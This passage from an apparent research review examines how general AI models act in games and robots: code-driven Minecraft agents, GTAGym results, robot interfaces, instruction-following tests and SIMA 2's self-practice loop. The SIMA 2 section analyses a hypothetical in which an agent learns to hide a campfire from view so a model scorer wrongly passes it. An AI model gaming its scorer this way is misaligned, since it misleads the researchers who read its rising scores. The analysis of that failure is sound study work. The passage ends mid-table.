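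One program also replaces a long series of decisions. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds. Lumine, which acts every 200 milliseconds, would make about 168 decisions in that time. If each decision had a 1% chance of causing an irreversible mistake, the agent would complete about 18% of tasks this long ($0.99^{168}$).

Programs also help agents react in time. Minecraft kept running while the agents decided what to do. About 81 days passed in the game, which take 27 hours at its normal speed of 20 minutes per day. Each agent called its model only about once every 16 seconds on average, far too slowly to dodge a monster. But a program can react in milliseconds while the model is still generating a response. For instance, the agents wrote a loop that kept a character afloat in water.

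In another case, an agent had to find an underground stronghold. It threw two Eyes of Ender from different places; these items fly towards the nearest stronghold. Its program recorded their positions every 50 milliseconds and calculated where the two paths would cross, whereas a person would have to judge both directions by eye. The calculated point was 43 metres from the right room and 1.3 kilometres from the team's village.

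The library also spares the agents much of what would be unfamiliar in a new game, such as finding out which button digs and how long to hold it. An agent in The Gunk would have such commands only if someone who understood the suction tool had written them. The Minecraft agents did have to learn some of the library's own oddities. Nineteen minutes into the run, one warned the others about a quirk in the crafting command, and a helper function with the fix ended up in 655 programs. The agent had discovered something useful about how an action works, but it did so by reading text. Faldor and colleagues write that playing from pixels with a keyboard and mouse "remains much harder".

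### Screenshots of a city that waits

GTAGym is closer to SIMA 2's tests because the models receive screenshots and reply with key presses and mouse movements. Chen and colleagues rebuilt 103 tasks from GTA V's missions in a browser-based 3D engine so a program could check the results. In the other 47 tasks, the model aims and shoots at targets in images from the game.

GPT-6 Astra completed 66.4% of the tasks when it received written instructions and a short history of recent screenshots. It completed 70.9% when the instruction appeared only in the first screenshot but OpenAI's coding tool Codex kept a longer history. Three people who had already finished GTA V averaged 89.8%. Results with Codex varied greatly between types of task:

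| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Going somewhere on foot, indoors, by climbing or through water | 100% | 100% |
| Following a moving target | 94.4% | 100% |
| Driving to a place | 71.7% | 90.0% |
| Stopping a moving vehicle | 41.0% | 82.1% |
| Escaping from pursuers | 25.0% | 81.3% |
| Flying and landing an aircraft | 8.3% | 45.8% |

The perfect scores on foot show that a general model can look at a picture of a street and press the right keys to reach its destination, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the 2025 conclusion. Even Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest model in the test, completed 24.2% of all tasks without Codex. However, the tasks differ from SIMA 2's, and these models had unlimited time to think.

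Fine control is the models' main remaining weakness. Chen and colleagues identified the first mistake in each of 565 attempts by six models. In 63.2% of attempts, that mistake was choosing the wrong direction, size or duration for an action, or failing to adjust a movement as the situation changed. Misreading the scene and planning badly were less common. In one flight, a GPT model reached the runway but corrected the plane's descent too late and crashed.

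The models also seem poor at choosing how long to hold a key, which matters for mechanics like The Gunk's suction tool. GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, completed 66.3% of the 3D tasks when the researchers capped each key press at half a second, 62.1% with a one-second cap and 60.5% with a two-second cap. These differences could be due to chance, but a model that chose durations well should not do worse with a higher cap, since it could still use short presses. With the two-second cap, two thirds of its actions lasted more than a second.

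When the game city kept running while GPT-6.1 Sol chose its next action, the model's score fell from 62.1% to 39.8%. It still completed every task on foot and indoors, but it failed every task that involved following, intercepting or escaping from someone. An average task took 448 seconds of game time and 32 decisions, or about 14 seconds per decision. The action itself took less than one second, and the rest of the delay was long enough for a car to leave the street. GPT-5.5 lost most of its shooting score in *OmniGameArena* for the same reason.

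The rebuilt city may also be easier than the real game. Qwen3.8-27B with Codex completed 15% of 100 tasks in GTA V itself, compared with about 25% of the rebuilt 3D tasks, although the tasks differed. Chen and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 50 newly generated walking tasks in the rebuilt city. Its success on the test's walking tasks rose from 54.2% to 72.9%, and its score in the real game rose from 15% to 23%, but its driving score stayed at 3.3%. With 100 tasks, the gain in the real game could be chance, but the walking results suggest that training in how to act still helps a smaller model, mostly with movements like those it practised.

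### Moving a robot's joints or telling it to walk

The effect of the interface is easier to measure with robots, because researchers can connect the same model to the same body in several ways. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) let models set the forces on a robot's joints, write a control program, or send simple commands to a pretrained policy that moved the joints.

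No model ever got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. When models moved a robot arm directly, the best completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. But when a pretrained policy turned commands like "forward" into steps, some models could steer a four-legged robot through simple environments. The researchers paused the simulator when models controlled robots directly, because controlling a legged robot in real time requires about 83 decisions per second and the models made 0.2 to 0.4.

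Berman and colleagues also invented TwinFlipper, a pinball-like game that no model could have seen before. The aim is to keep a ball in the air with a set of flippers. Newer models generally did no better than older ones on their first attempts, but they improved more over later attempts. This suggests that much of the progress up to July 2026 was in learning from failure, which a zero-shot test would not have shown.

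The humanoid test from November also gave the models practice. For each task, a model had five attempts in different scenes and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every attempt. The models did much worse at picking up household objects. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they got five dishes into the rack, and none of them got any laundry into a washing machine.

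These successes are more impressive if the simulator kept running while the models thought than if it paused, though this matters less for an abacus, which stays still in the meantime. In some other tests of the same family of models, the simulator had to wait. Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that 30 seconds of humanoid movement took 250 model calls of about 40 seconds each, or 2.8 hours in total, with the physics paused while the model thought.

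General models can beat systems built to control robots. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra outperformed existing methods by a wide margin under a common protocol, but that its success depended critically on the action interface. Language models also took the first two places in a ranking by the evaluation company Playground (*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, 2026), ahead of every dedicated robot control system. However, the language models were slow, and most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

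### How much of the 2025 conclusion still holds?

A model that can act through code no longer needs training on recorded play, at least in a world it knows well and for which somebody has written a good library. A model that uses screenshots, a keyboard and a mouse no longer always needs training to act in tasks that don't require quick responses, such as walking to a place or exploring a building. Models still need that training for flying, where GPT-6 Astra failed more than 90% of the time even though the world paused, and largely for controlling a robot's joints directly.

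Fast-moving tasks are harder to classify. GPT-6.1 Sol followed its target in 83.3% of attempts when the world paused while it responded, and in none when the world kept moving. The model could do the task but was too slow, so a faster model might succeed without any game training. For now, an agent that has to chase an animal in real time still needs something like SIMA 2 or Lumine, whose developers trained them to respond quickly.

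These results also provide little evidence about unfamiliar mechanics. Walking and driving in GTAGym follow the conventions of many other games, and the models in the humanoid test could practise first. In *OmniGameArena*, which used new games and also paused them, the best general models' scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.84.

The newest models have probably also had some training in how to act. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, notes that OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as much better than earlier models at controlling computers. Training for that probably included many examples of looking at a screen, moving a mouse and checking what changed, which are also the basic steps of playing a game. Game-TARS played Minecraft better after training that included recordings of other computer work. DeepMind's researchers may therefore have been right that models need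 explicit training to act, even if much of that training can take place in ordinary software instead of 3D games.

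## Is the agent following the instruction or doing what the scene suggests?

An agent can complete a task without understanding the instruction. Abi Raad and colleagues describe a scene with a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, where the instruction is to cut the carrot on the board. An agent that has seen many players do this could guess the task from the objects alone. It would pass the test, but might also cut the carrot when asked to put the knife away.

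An agent can complete some game tasks by guessing the goal from the scene. Even NitroGen, which takes no instructions, completes some tasks whose opening view makes the goal clear. An agent that succeeds in an unfamiliar game may therefore only be repeating behaviour it already learned that happens to suit the new scene, not following the instruction.

### Taking the instruction away

In a language ablation, researchers remove the instruction to see how much of the performance depends on it. Abi Raad and colleagues trained a version of SIMA that never received instructions and tested it on a set of tasks in No Man's Sky. It completed 11% of them, compared with 34% for the normal agent and 60% for experienced players. It also did significantly worse than the normal agent in all seven of the study's main test environments.

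The 23-point difference is good evidence that SIMA uses its instructions. But some tasks were as simple as "walk forward", which an agent may do without being told. If SIMA also succeeded on every task the other agent completed, habit could explain about a third of SIMA's successes (11 out of 34). Players sometimes failed even when they understood the instruction. For instance, a player told to recharge the mining beam might open the starship menu first, which counted as a failure.

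Researchers can also test an agent with a blank instruction, without retraining it. This shows how much that agent relies on words. By contrast, an agent trained without instructions learns to act on the scenes as well as it can, so its score shows how well the task can be done from the scenes alone. An agent given a blank instruction might fail only because it never saw one in training, so success is more informative than failure.

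Abi Raad and colleagues recommend testing several instructions from the same starting state, because an agent that does the same thing whatever the instruction can't complete them all. In their research environments, they also interrupted the agent with a second instruction before it had finished the first, to see whether it would switch.

### Making the instruction count for more

SIMA uses classifier-free guidance to strengthen the effect of the instruction. At each step, the agent computes its policy twice, once with the instruction and once without, and then exaggerates the difference:

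$$\pi_{\text{CFG}} = \pi(\text{image}, \text{language}) + \lambda\,\big(\pi(\text{image}, \text{language}) - \pi(\text{image}, \cdot)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the policy's logits, the raw scores it gives actions before turning them into probabilities. The dot marks the missing instruction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. With $\lambda = 0$, the agent acts as it would without guidance.

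Suppose the agent is in the kitchen and can either cut the carrot or lift it. Without an instruction, its scores are 2 for cutting and 0 for lifting, so it cuts 88% of the time. The instruction "lift the carrot" changes both scores to 1, which makes the two actions equally likely. Guidance with $\lambda = 1$ then adds each score's change to its new value, giving 1 + (1 − 2) = 0 for cutting and 1 + (1 − 0) = 2 for lifting. This offsets the agent's default preference for cutting, so it now lifts the carrot 88% of the time.

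SIMA did noticeably worse without guidance, but still significantly better than the agent given no instructions. Abi Raad and colleagues measured this only in three research environments (Construction Lab, the Playhouse and WorldLab), so it is unclear how much guidance contributed to the 34% in No Man's Sky.

### Robots that reach for the usual place

Robot researchers have examined this problem more closely, and their results are much worse. Many of them test on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. The test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved very slightly, and many vision-language-action models (VLAs) score over 90%.

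In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the tasks in ways that a person would barely notice or easily handle. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot still reached for the salad dressing and moved almost exactly as before. When they removed the dressing, the robot grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup.

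Success rates fell from over 90% to as low as 0% when the researchers moved the objects or altered the task. With objects in new positions, π0.5, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks, while its predecessor π0 and the older OpenVLA scored zero. Moving an object tests whether the robot can find it as well as whether it follows the instruction, so these failures are only partly about language.

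In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with seven kinds of change. Modest changes to the camera's position or the arm's starting pose could reduce success from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instruction lowered success by an average of 25 percentage points, less than almost any other change. Two further tests suggest that the models do not understand language well, despite this smaller drop.

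In the first test, a model called OpenVLA-OFT received blank instructions, and its success rate on tasks that involve picking out an object hardly changed. In the second, the instruction named a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

Fei and colleagues' conclusion that models tend to ignore instructions completely is too strong for some of the ten models. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 26.8% when the instruction was reworded, and a policy that ignored the words wouldn't have been affected.

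The same reasoning applies to good scores. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that a newer policy succeeds on 91.2% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks with reworded instructions. The rewording doesn't change the task, so a policy could reach this score either by understanding the instructions or by ignoring them.

### How much does the scene give away?

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, propose a way to measure the problem. Scene entropy is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the task once the starting scene is known:

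$$H_{\text{scene}} = \sum_{s} p(s)\,H_s, \qquad H_s = \sum_{t} p(t \mid s)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(t \mid s)}$$

Here $H_s$ is the entropy of scene $s$, $p(s)$ is the share of training recordings that start from that scene, and $p(t \mid s)$ is the share of those recordings in which the task is $t$. If every scene comes with only one task, the entropy is zero and the agent never needs to read the instruction. If a scene comes with $K$ equally common tasks, $H_s = \log_2 K$.

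RoboFollow, the researchers' own benchmark, has 75 training tasks in six starting scenes. Four of the scenes have 16 tasks each, one has seven and one has four. Every task has the same number of recordings, so a scene with 16 tasks has an entropy of 4 bits, the scene with seven has about 2.807 and the scene with four has 2. The large scenes contain 64 of the 75 tasks, and the weighted average is

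$$\frac{64 \times 4 + 7 \times 2.807 + 4 \times 2}{75} \approx 3.782 \text{ bits}$$

The same calculation gives 0.880 bits for LIBERO. Guessing the task from the starting scene alone is like choosing among about 14 equally likely tasks in RoboFollow and fewer than two in LIBERO.

A policy that can't read instructions could still learn one task for each scene. In RoboFollow, it could complete at most six of the 75 tasks, or 8%. LIBERO's four groups of ten tasks have entropies of 0, 0, 3.322 and 0.200 bits, which correspond to ten, ten, one and nine scenes. The same policy could therefore complete 30 of LIBERO's 40 tasks, or 75%.

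Fei and colleagues report that, with blank instructions, OpenVLA-OFT got significantly worse only on LIBERO's long tasks, the group with 0.200 bits. It should have got worse most in the group with 3.322 bits, where ten tasks share one scene and a policy without instructions can expect to get about one in ten right. Either the model had some other clue to the task or the report's wording leaves that group out.

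### Same words, different block

RoboFollow's tasks take place on a simulated table with simple objects such as blocks, balls and bowls. They cover spatial relations ("to the right of"), properties such as colour and size, the route and final orientation of an object, and simple logic ("if A then do B else do C"). Each policy trained on 50 recordings per task, 3,750 in total, and then faced four levels of test. In one example, the robot has to pick up a block:

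| Level | Layout | Instruction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | As in training | As in training | "The block to the right of the red ball" |
| L1 | Changed | As in training | The red and green balls have swapped places, so the same words now refer to a different block |
| L2 | As in training | New combination of familiar words | "The block to the left of the red cylinder", which is the same block as in L0 |
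| L3 | Changed | New combination of familiar words | "The block to the right of the green ball" |

The movements needed at every level also occur in the training recordings, so a policy shouldn't fail for lack of a physical skill.

To check this, the researchers scored intent and execution separately. The intent score measures whether the robot goes for the right object, place or route, and the execution score measures whether it completes the movement. A robot that reaches for the right block and drops it gets credit for intent but not execution. One that first handles the wrong object loses points even if the table ends up looking right. A fifth of the score depends on whether the robot stops when it has finished.

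The table shows intent scores, in per cent, on the tasks about spatial relations:

| Policy | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.1 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 44.9 |
| π0 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 15.7 |
| ACoT-VLA | 100.0 | 8.7 | 60.9 | 48.0 |
| Lingbot-VLA | 80.9 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 46.4 |
| π0.5 with blank instructions | 16.0 | 0.5 | 16.6 | 17.4 |

When the objects swapped places, π0's score fell from 98.2% to 0.0%. Random choices would sometimes be right, so a score of zero suggests that π0 consistently reached for where the correct block used to be. π0.5 lost more than half of its score. When it chose the right block at L1, it could nearly always pick it up (its execution score was 43.8% and its intent score was 45.5%), so poor grasping doesn't explain the drop.

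π0 did much better with colours, sizes and shapes. On those tasks, it still scored 77.5% after objects had moved, the same as π0.5. It had therefore connected some words with the things they describe, but not phrases such as "to the right of the red ball".

Some low scores in the study aren't evidence of poor understanding. OpenVLA-OFT scored only 9.8% on spatial relations at L0. It hadn't learned the training tasks, so its failures at the other levels are weak evidence of how it uses language.

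The last row of the table shows that π0.5 depends heavily on its instructions. With blank instructions, it completed 6.3% of the spatial tasks at L0, which is what a policy would score by always doing the same one of the 16 tasks. Averaged over all tasks and levels, its completion rate was 5.2% with blank instructions and 47.3% with real ones.

So π0.5 needs the words but often misapplies them, which may be due to its training data. In a given scene, the objects moved by only one or two centimetres between recordings, so "the block to the right of the red ball" was always in nearly the same place. A policy could treat each of the 16 instructions as a code for a movement. High scene entropy forces a policy to tell instructions apart, but not to learn what they mean. Learning that requires recordings in which the same words lead to different places.

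### A robot that may just like the blue cube

Guo and colleagues also tried π0.5 on a real robot, with five attempts at each instruction. It succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts on eight training instructions and in 6 of 40 on eight new ones. The mix of tasks doesn't explain the drop, because the new instructions included more of the easier picking tasks (six, against four in training) and fewer stacking tasks, which should have raised the score.

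All six successes came from two of the new instructions. The robot picked up "the blue cube" in four attempts and "the larger blue object" in two, and it failed all 30 attempts at the other six instructions. In at least one of those failures, it was asked for the red cube and tried to pick up the blue one. It may therefore tend to reach for the blue cube whatever it is told, though eight instructions are too few to be sure. If it does, even the four successes with "the blue cube" are weak evidence that it understood the words.

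### A better reader isn't enough

One possible explanation is that the vision-language model inside the policy can't understand the scene. Guo and colleagues asked 20 questions about the picture, such as the colour of the rightmost cube. The fine-tuned model inside π0.5 answered three correctly, while Qwen3-VL, a newer model of similar size, answered 19 correctly.

The researchers then built a policy on Qwen3-VL and trained it on the 16 tasks about object properties. These are the intent scores, in per cent, along with those of π0.5 trained on the same tasks:

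| Policy | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.6 | 75.7 | 37.8 | 45.8 |
| Policy built on Qwen3-VL | 67.9 | 6.3 | 31.1 | 14.8 |
| π0.5 with guidance at 1.2 | 55.9 | 50.4 | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| π0.5 with guidance at 1.5 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 28.6 | 24.6 |

The policy with the better reader did worse at every level. Training it on questions about pictures at the same time, so that it wouldn't forget how to answer them, didn't help. Its L1 score stayed below 4% with all three sets of questions the researchers tried. Evidently, a policy that can say which cube is on the right won't necessarily use that knowledge to move the robot.

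A fair test of the vision-language model would change only that model, but these two policies also use different networks to produce movements. π0.5 had already learned from a lot of robot data, which the new policy may have lacked. The new policy also learned the training tasks less well.

### Why guidance helped SIMA and hurt the robot

Guidance is meant to make a policy follow its instruction more closely, but it reduced π0.5's scores at every level, including on the training tasks. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the prediction the policy makes without an instruction, which guidance subtracts. In a scene with one obvious task, the policy consistently predicts the usual movement, so subtracting that prediction leaves what the instruction adds. When a scene has 16 equally common tasks, the prediction is mostly noise because the policy has to guess between 16 movements, and guidance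 amplifies this noise along with the instruction's effect.

This probably explains part of the difference, but SIMA's tests also used several instructions from one starting state. The kind of action may matter too. SIMA scores a fixed set of keys and mouse movements, and guidance only makes some of them more likely. π0.5 produces continuous movements, which guidance could push too far. For example, if the correct block is 10 cm to the right of the average position of all the blocks, adding a fifth of that distance sends the arm towards a point 12 cm to the right, where it may miss the block. The real calculation takes several steps and is less simple. Nobody appears to have tested which explanation matters more.

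*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) applies guidance to a newer model in the same family as π0.5, but uses it to exaggerate the effect of the prompt's speed and quality labels rather than the instruction. Without a quality label, the prompt still specifies the task, so the predictions with and without the label differ mainly in how the policy does the task. This fits Guo and colleagues' explanation, and it suggests that guidance can be useful for continuous movements as long as the rest of the prompt still makes clear what to do.

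### Would more varied training fix it?

One objection to these results is that the policies in RoboFollow and LIBERO were fine-tuned on small sets of recordings with few layouts, so training barely required them to learn what the words mean. A policy trained on "to the right of" in thousands of rooms might do much better.

Some kinds of extra data help only a little. Guo and colleagues varied π0.5's training data for the object-property tasks. Doubling the recordings from 25 to 50 per task raised its L2 intent score from 33.5% to 37.8%. Using five wordings of each instruction instead of one raised L3 from 41.5% to 53.0% but left L2 at about 32%. The researchers didn't try more layouts, the change most likely to stop a policy from memorising places. Earlier experiments, in which SmolVLA learned to associate objects with regions of the table, suggest the same weakness.

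Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings with varied cameras, lighting, layouts and wording. Its overall success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its success rate with new camera positions rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. But the training recordings contained the same kinds of change as the test, and success with new starting poses for the arm reached only 30.3%. Success on reworded instructions rose from 81.0% to 85.8%, but we can't tell from this whether the model had started to use the instructions.

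The best evidence for the reply comes from π0.7. Physical Intelligence trained it on recordings from many robots and homes, videos of people, material from the web, and failed attempts labelled as such. Ai and colleagues tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data. Across 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions in a row, π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than π0.5 or its successor π0.6. It was also better at unusual requests, such as picking up the object one would use to eat soup.

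Two further tests gave the robot instructions that went against the patterns in its training data. In that data, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. In the first test, the robot had to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. In the second, it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when the recordings only showed food going the other way. A policy that does what the scene suggests will fail both tests. π0.7 did significantly better than the older models on both.

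In the microwave test, however, π0.7 needed a second model, which turned the instruction into a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. Ai and colleagues call these pictures critical for success on this task. A policy that can match a picture doesn't have to interpret "from the microwave to the fridge". The second model had learned from a huge number of web images and videos, so much of the understanding may have come from that training.

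Ai and colleagues also tested the effect of variety directly. They trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of its robot data and another without a random fifth. The first did much worse on short tasks that were new to the robot, although both had the same amount of data. This is good evidence that variety matters for new tasks. They didn't measure whether variety also makes a robot less likely to ignore an instruction.

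π0.7 differs from π0.5 in its prompts, memory and base model as well as its data, so we can't attribute all of its improvement to variety. Its success rates are often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar ones, which leaves a much smaller gap than most of those in RoboFollow. But the tasks are different, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that in such a large dataset it is hard to tell which tasks are truly new. Fine-tuning π0.7 on RoboFollow's recordings and running all four levels would make the comparison fair. It would also show whether a policy keeps its understanding of language after training on a small set of layouts.

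### From table tops to games

Like these robots, game agents learn by copying recorded actions, so they can pick up the same kind of shortcut. But they have less opportunity to memorise positions, because the camera in a 3D game moves with the player and a tree may appear anywhere on the screen or not at all. A policy that had learned to click at one fixed point would fail even in training. SIMA's recordings also came from many scenes and contained many different requests. π0's fall to zero is therefore a poor guide to how badly a game agent would do if somebody moved a tree.

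Habits tied to objects or situations are a more serious concern. Players with an axe in front of a tree nearly always chop it down, so a game agent may learn to do this whatever the instruction is. SIMA 1 completed only two types of Minecraft task, and habit might explain both. Without using the instruction, an agent could harvest dirt by looking at the ground and holding down the left mouse button, and fight a spider by hitting back when attacked.

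The ablation in No Man's Sky is good evidence that SIMA 1 doesn't ignore language, but that game was in its training data. In games left out of training, SIMA 1 still beat the agent that received no instructions in nearly every case. No such ablation seems to be public for SIMA 2 in ASKA or Minecraft. The closest evidence is the demonstration in which SIMA 2, with Gemini Pro's help, did the opposite of each instruction, which habit couldn't explain.

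Unfamiliar mechanics make it harder to tell whether an agent is following the instruction, because an on-screen cue suggests a task as well as a control. In The Gunk, an agent near the gunk that sees the word ABSORB may start to suck up the gunk whether or not anybody asked it to. Its success would show that it can use the cue, but not that it understood the request.

Researchers could test which of these an agent is doing by starting it from the same save file with four different instructions: clear the gunk, scan the nearest plant, climb the ledge, or walk past the gunk without touching it. If each instruction is given equally often, the scene entropy is 2 bits, and an agent that always did what the scene suggested would succeed 25% of the time. Researchers could also score intent and execution separately, as in RoboFollow. An agent that aims the tool at the gunk but releases the button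 too early has understood the request but failed at the mechanic. If it clears the gunk perfectly when told to walk past it, it has carried out the mechanic but failed to understand the request.

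## Can an agent learn a new world's mechanics by practising?

In most of the tests so far, an agent gets one try at a task in a new world, but some mechanics can't be reliably guessed on the first try. Suppose a tree falls either after five quick clicks or after one long press, nothing on the screen shows which, and other games use both rules equally often. However much the agent knows about other games, it will guess wrong half the time on its first tree, so no agent could beat a zero-shot score of 50%. On its second tree, it should be right every time. It is therefore more useful to measure how quickly the agent stops making the mistake.

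*SIMA 2* similarly argues that it may be unreasonable to expect an agent to handle new objects or mechanics straight away. People often can't either, but they pick up the basics of ASKA or Minecraft within two or three tasks.

An agent can keep what it learns in its memory or in its weights. AdA adapts to hidden rules within a few attempts using memory alone, and the models in LastStand carried written advice from one round to the next. SIMA 2's memory holds only a few recent frames and notes, so lasting improvement requires further training.

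### How SIMA 2 practises

SIMA 2 practised in ASKA, a game left out of its original training, with the help of two other Gemini models. One watched the game and proposed instructions that the agent could probably carry out from where it was, such as putting out a nearby campfire. The other rated a video of each attempt from 0 to 100 using written criteria, which included whether the agent completed the task and whether it did anything unnecessary. A score of 50 or more counted as success. The researchers trained the agent on the scored attempts, then used the new version to produce more.

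The scorer uses only the video, so nobody has to write a success check for each task or access the game's internal data. The task setter can also use the scores to set more tasks in the skills where the agent is weak.

People intervened in this training, although DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2* describes the agent as improving "entirely independently of human-generated demonstrations and intervention". They supplied the tasks for one experiment, adjusted the scoring criteria until the scores matched human preferences between pairs of attempts, and told the task setter to concentrate on skills that help a player progress in the game. The announcement is right about demonstrations, since the training used no human recordings of ASKA.

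*GameBoyWorlds* uses a similar loop in its Pokémon games. A model proposes a task, tries it and judges its own success. It discards the tasks it fails and practises the others from slightly altered starting states, and its successful attempts become data for behavioural cloning. This could be a poor way to learn a new mechanic, because a model that can't yet use the mechanic will fail tasks that need it and discard them. SIMA 2's loop, by contrast, can return to tasks the agent has failed.

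### What changed in ASKA

SIMA 2 first practised a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, such as gathering berries, sleeping in the shelter, walking to the rain collector and opening the workshop hut's menu. It initially scored above 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks, but after several rounds of training it scored above 50 on all of them. Its average score rose above that of people who had played the game for several hours or more.

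This result shows learning, not generalisation, because the agent practised the same tasks it was later tested on. It could have learned each task separately. If practice and testing used the same save files, which the researchers don't specify, it could even have learned the route to one particular rain collector. A task's score is presumably an average over attempts, so a score above 50 doesn't mean every attempt worked. For example, an agent that scores 90 on six attempts and 10 on four averages 58.

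In the second experiment, the task setter chose the tasks. SIMA 2 had struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, so the task setter had it practise crafting until it could use the menu. A person then gave the practised agent instructions one at a time, leading it through the tools and buildings players have to unlock. The practised agent built a shelter within an hour and got much further than SIMA 1 or the unpractised SIMA 2.

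The shelter is better evidence that the agent had learned a mechanic. Nobody had shown it how to use the crafting menu, and it had to complete several steps in the right order to build anything. The game also determines whether the shelter gets built, so success doesn't depend on a scorer's judgement of the video. However, the person giving the instructions could have unintentionally helped one agent more than another, and the researchers don't say how many times they ran this test.

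The SIMA 2 paper also doesn't report how many hours or attempts the practice took. If SIMA 2 needed thousands of attempts to learn one menu, it can learn new mechanics, but far less efficiently than people.

### Can a Gemini model mark another Gemini model's work?

The agent, the task setter and the scorer all come from the same family of models, so they may make the same errors about a game. If Gemini classifies a smouldering campfire as out, SIMA 2 may leave campfires smouldering and still get high scores.

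A simplified calculation shows which errors matter. Suppose the scorer judges 90% of successes and 90% of failures correctly, which is close to the accuracy of the human raters in the Playhouse. After each round, the agent learns to imitate the attempts that the scorer passed. If its success rate was $p$, its new success rate is

$$p' = \frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p)}$$

Starting from a 1% success rate, the agent would succeed in about 8% of attempts after one round, 45% after two, 88% after three and 98% after four. Practice can therefore work for a mechanic that the agent almost never gets right at first. The agent needs only a few lucky successes to start improving, even if the scorer makes random mistakes.

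Consistent mistakes are much more harmful. Suppose that in another 1% of its early attempts, the agent turns away so that the campfire leaves the screen, and the scorer always counts this as putting the fire out. The scorer passes this trick slightly more often than a real success, so imitation favours it. After four rounds, the agent would use the trick in 60% of its attempts and put the fire out in only 39%. The scorer would pass about 95% of all attempts, and the researchers would see a steadily rising score. (SIMA 2's real training may differ, since the researchers don't describe exactly how they use the scores.)

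The researchers compared the scorer's ratings with human preferences on only a small set of attempts. A scorer that is accurate on ordinary attempts may be less accurate on attempts by an agent trained to score highly. They could check this by having people rate the practised agent's videos, or by running the agent on the ASKA tests that use on-screen text, which they had already built for the zero-shot comparison, but they report neither.

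The comparison with experienced players also depends on the scorer, and the criteria may put people at a disadvantage. A person who looks around before picking berries may lose points for an unnecessary action, even though the berries end up in the basket.

### From city streets to the countryside

The researchers then ran the same loop in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3. They had SIMA 2 practise in urban scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and tested it in natural scenes, on tasks such as going to a red mushroom. After practice, its scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and it also did better than the original agent on most of the natural tasks.

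SIMA 2's improvement in natural scenes shows generalisation, because it had not practised there. But most of the tasks again involved walking to something, so the agent may just have become better at searching, approaching a target and stopping on arrival, skills that are useful in any world.

ASKA's crafting menu was a new mechanic for SIMA 2, but the agent used it in the same game where it had practised. The Genie 3 test put the agent in new worlds, but they contained no new mechanic. To test a new mechanic and a new world together, researchers could let the agent practise crafting in ASKA, then put it and a copy without that practice in another survival game that neither had played. If the practised agent learned the new game's crafting menu in fewer attempts than the copy, it would have gained something more general than the layout of ASKA's menu.

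Generated worlds could supply a huge number of practice environments, but they may not be suitable for learning mechanics yet. According to *Genie 3*, a keynote abstract from the AI research conference NeurIPS, Genie 3's worlds stay consistent for minutes, and a user can change them with text while they run. Its successor, Genie 4, came out in October 2026. The Genie 4 product page reports no agent trained or tested in its worlds, and Hadsell and colleagues list learning new skills there as a future application for agents like SIMA. In their robotics experiment, the model Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. Genie 4 therefore works from a description of what should happen, whereas an agent like SIMA 2 has to make it happen by pressing keys.

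Genie 4 supports only about a minute of continuous interaction, whereas SIMA 2 had an hour to build its shelter. Objects can shift or change over time, which would make it hard to learn a rule that depends on them. Text is often legible only if the user's description of the world included it, so a prompt such as ABSORB might come out garbled. Genie 4 can add game-like elements to a scene, though. One sample description asks for a ski run with arrows, route markers and targets that look like coins to collect.

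A simulator written in code has fixed rules, and a model can now build one for itself. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes how Argon controlled a four-legged robot with an arm that had to step on a bin's foot pedal and throw away drinks cans. Argon built a working copy of the bin in the physics simulator MuJoCo to practise on. Building that copy required prior knowledge, or an assumption, that the pedal opens the lid. A robot can learn how to place its foot from this kind of practice, but it can't discover that a real bin works differently.

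### Twenty games with strange rules

The text games in Learn2Play Bench have deliberately odd rules and avoid several of these problems. A program calculates every score, so no model has to judge a video. Li and colleagues let each agent play 15 of the games five times in a row and the five hardest ones ten times. The agents' weights never change, so the agents can improve only through what they remember or write down.

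In the table, a score of 100 is the best known or estimated result for a game. The gain is the average score of the last two or three plays minus the average of the first two or three. OpenCode and Claude Code are coding tools that let a model reread earlier results and write programs to test its ideas.

| Player | Peak score | Average score | Gain |
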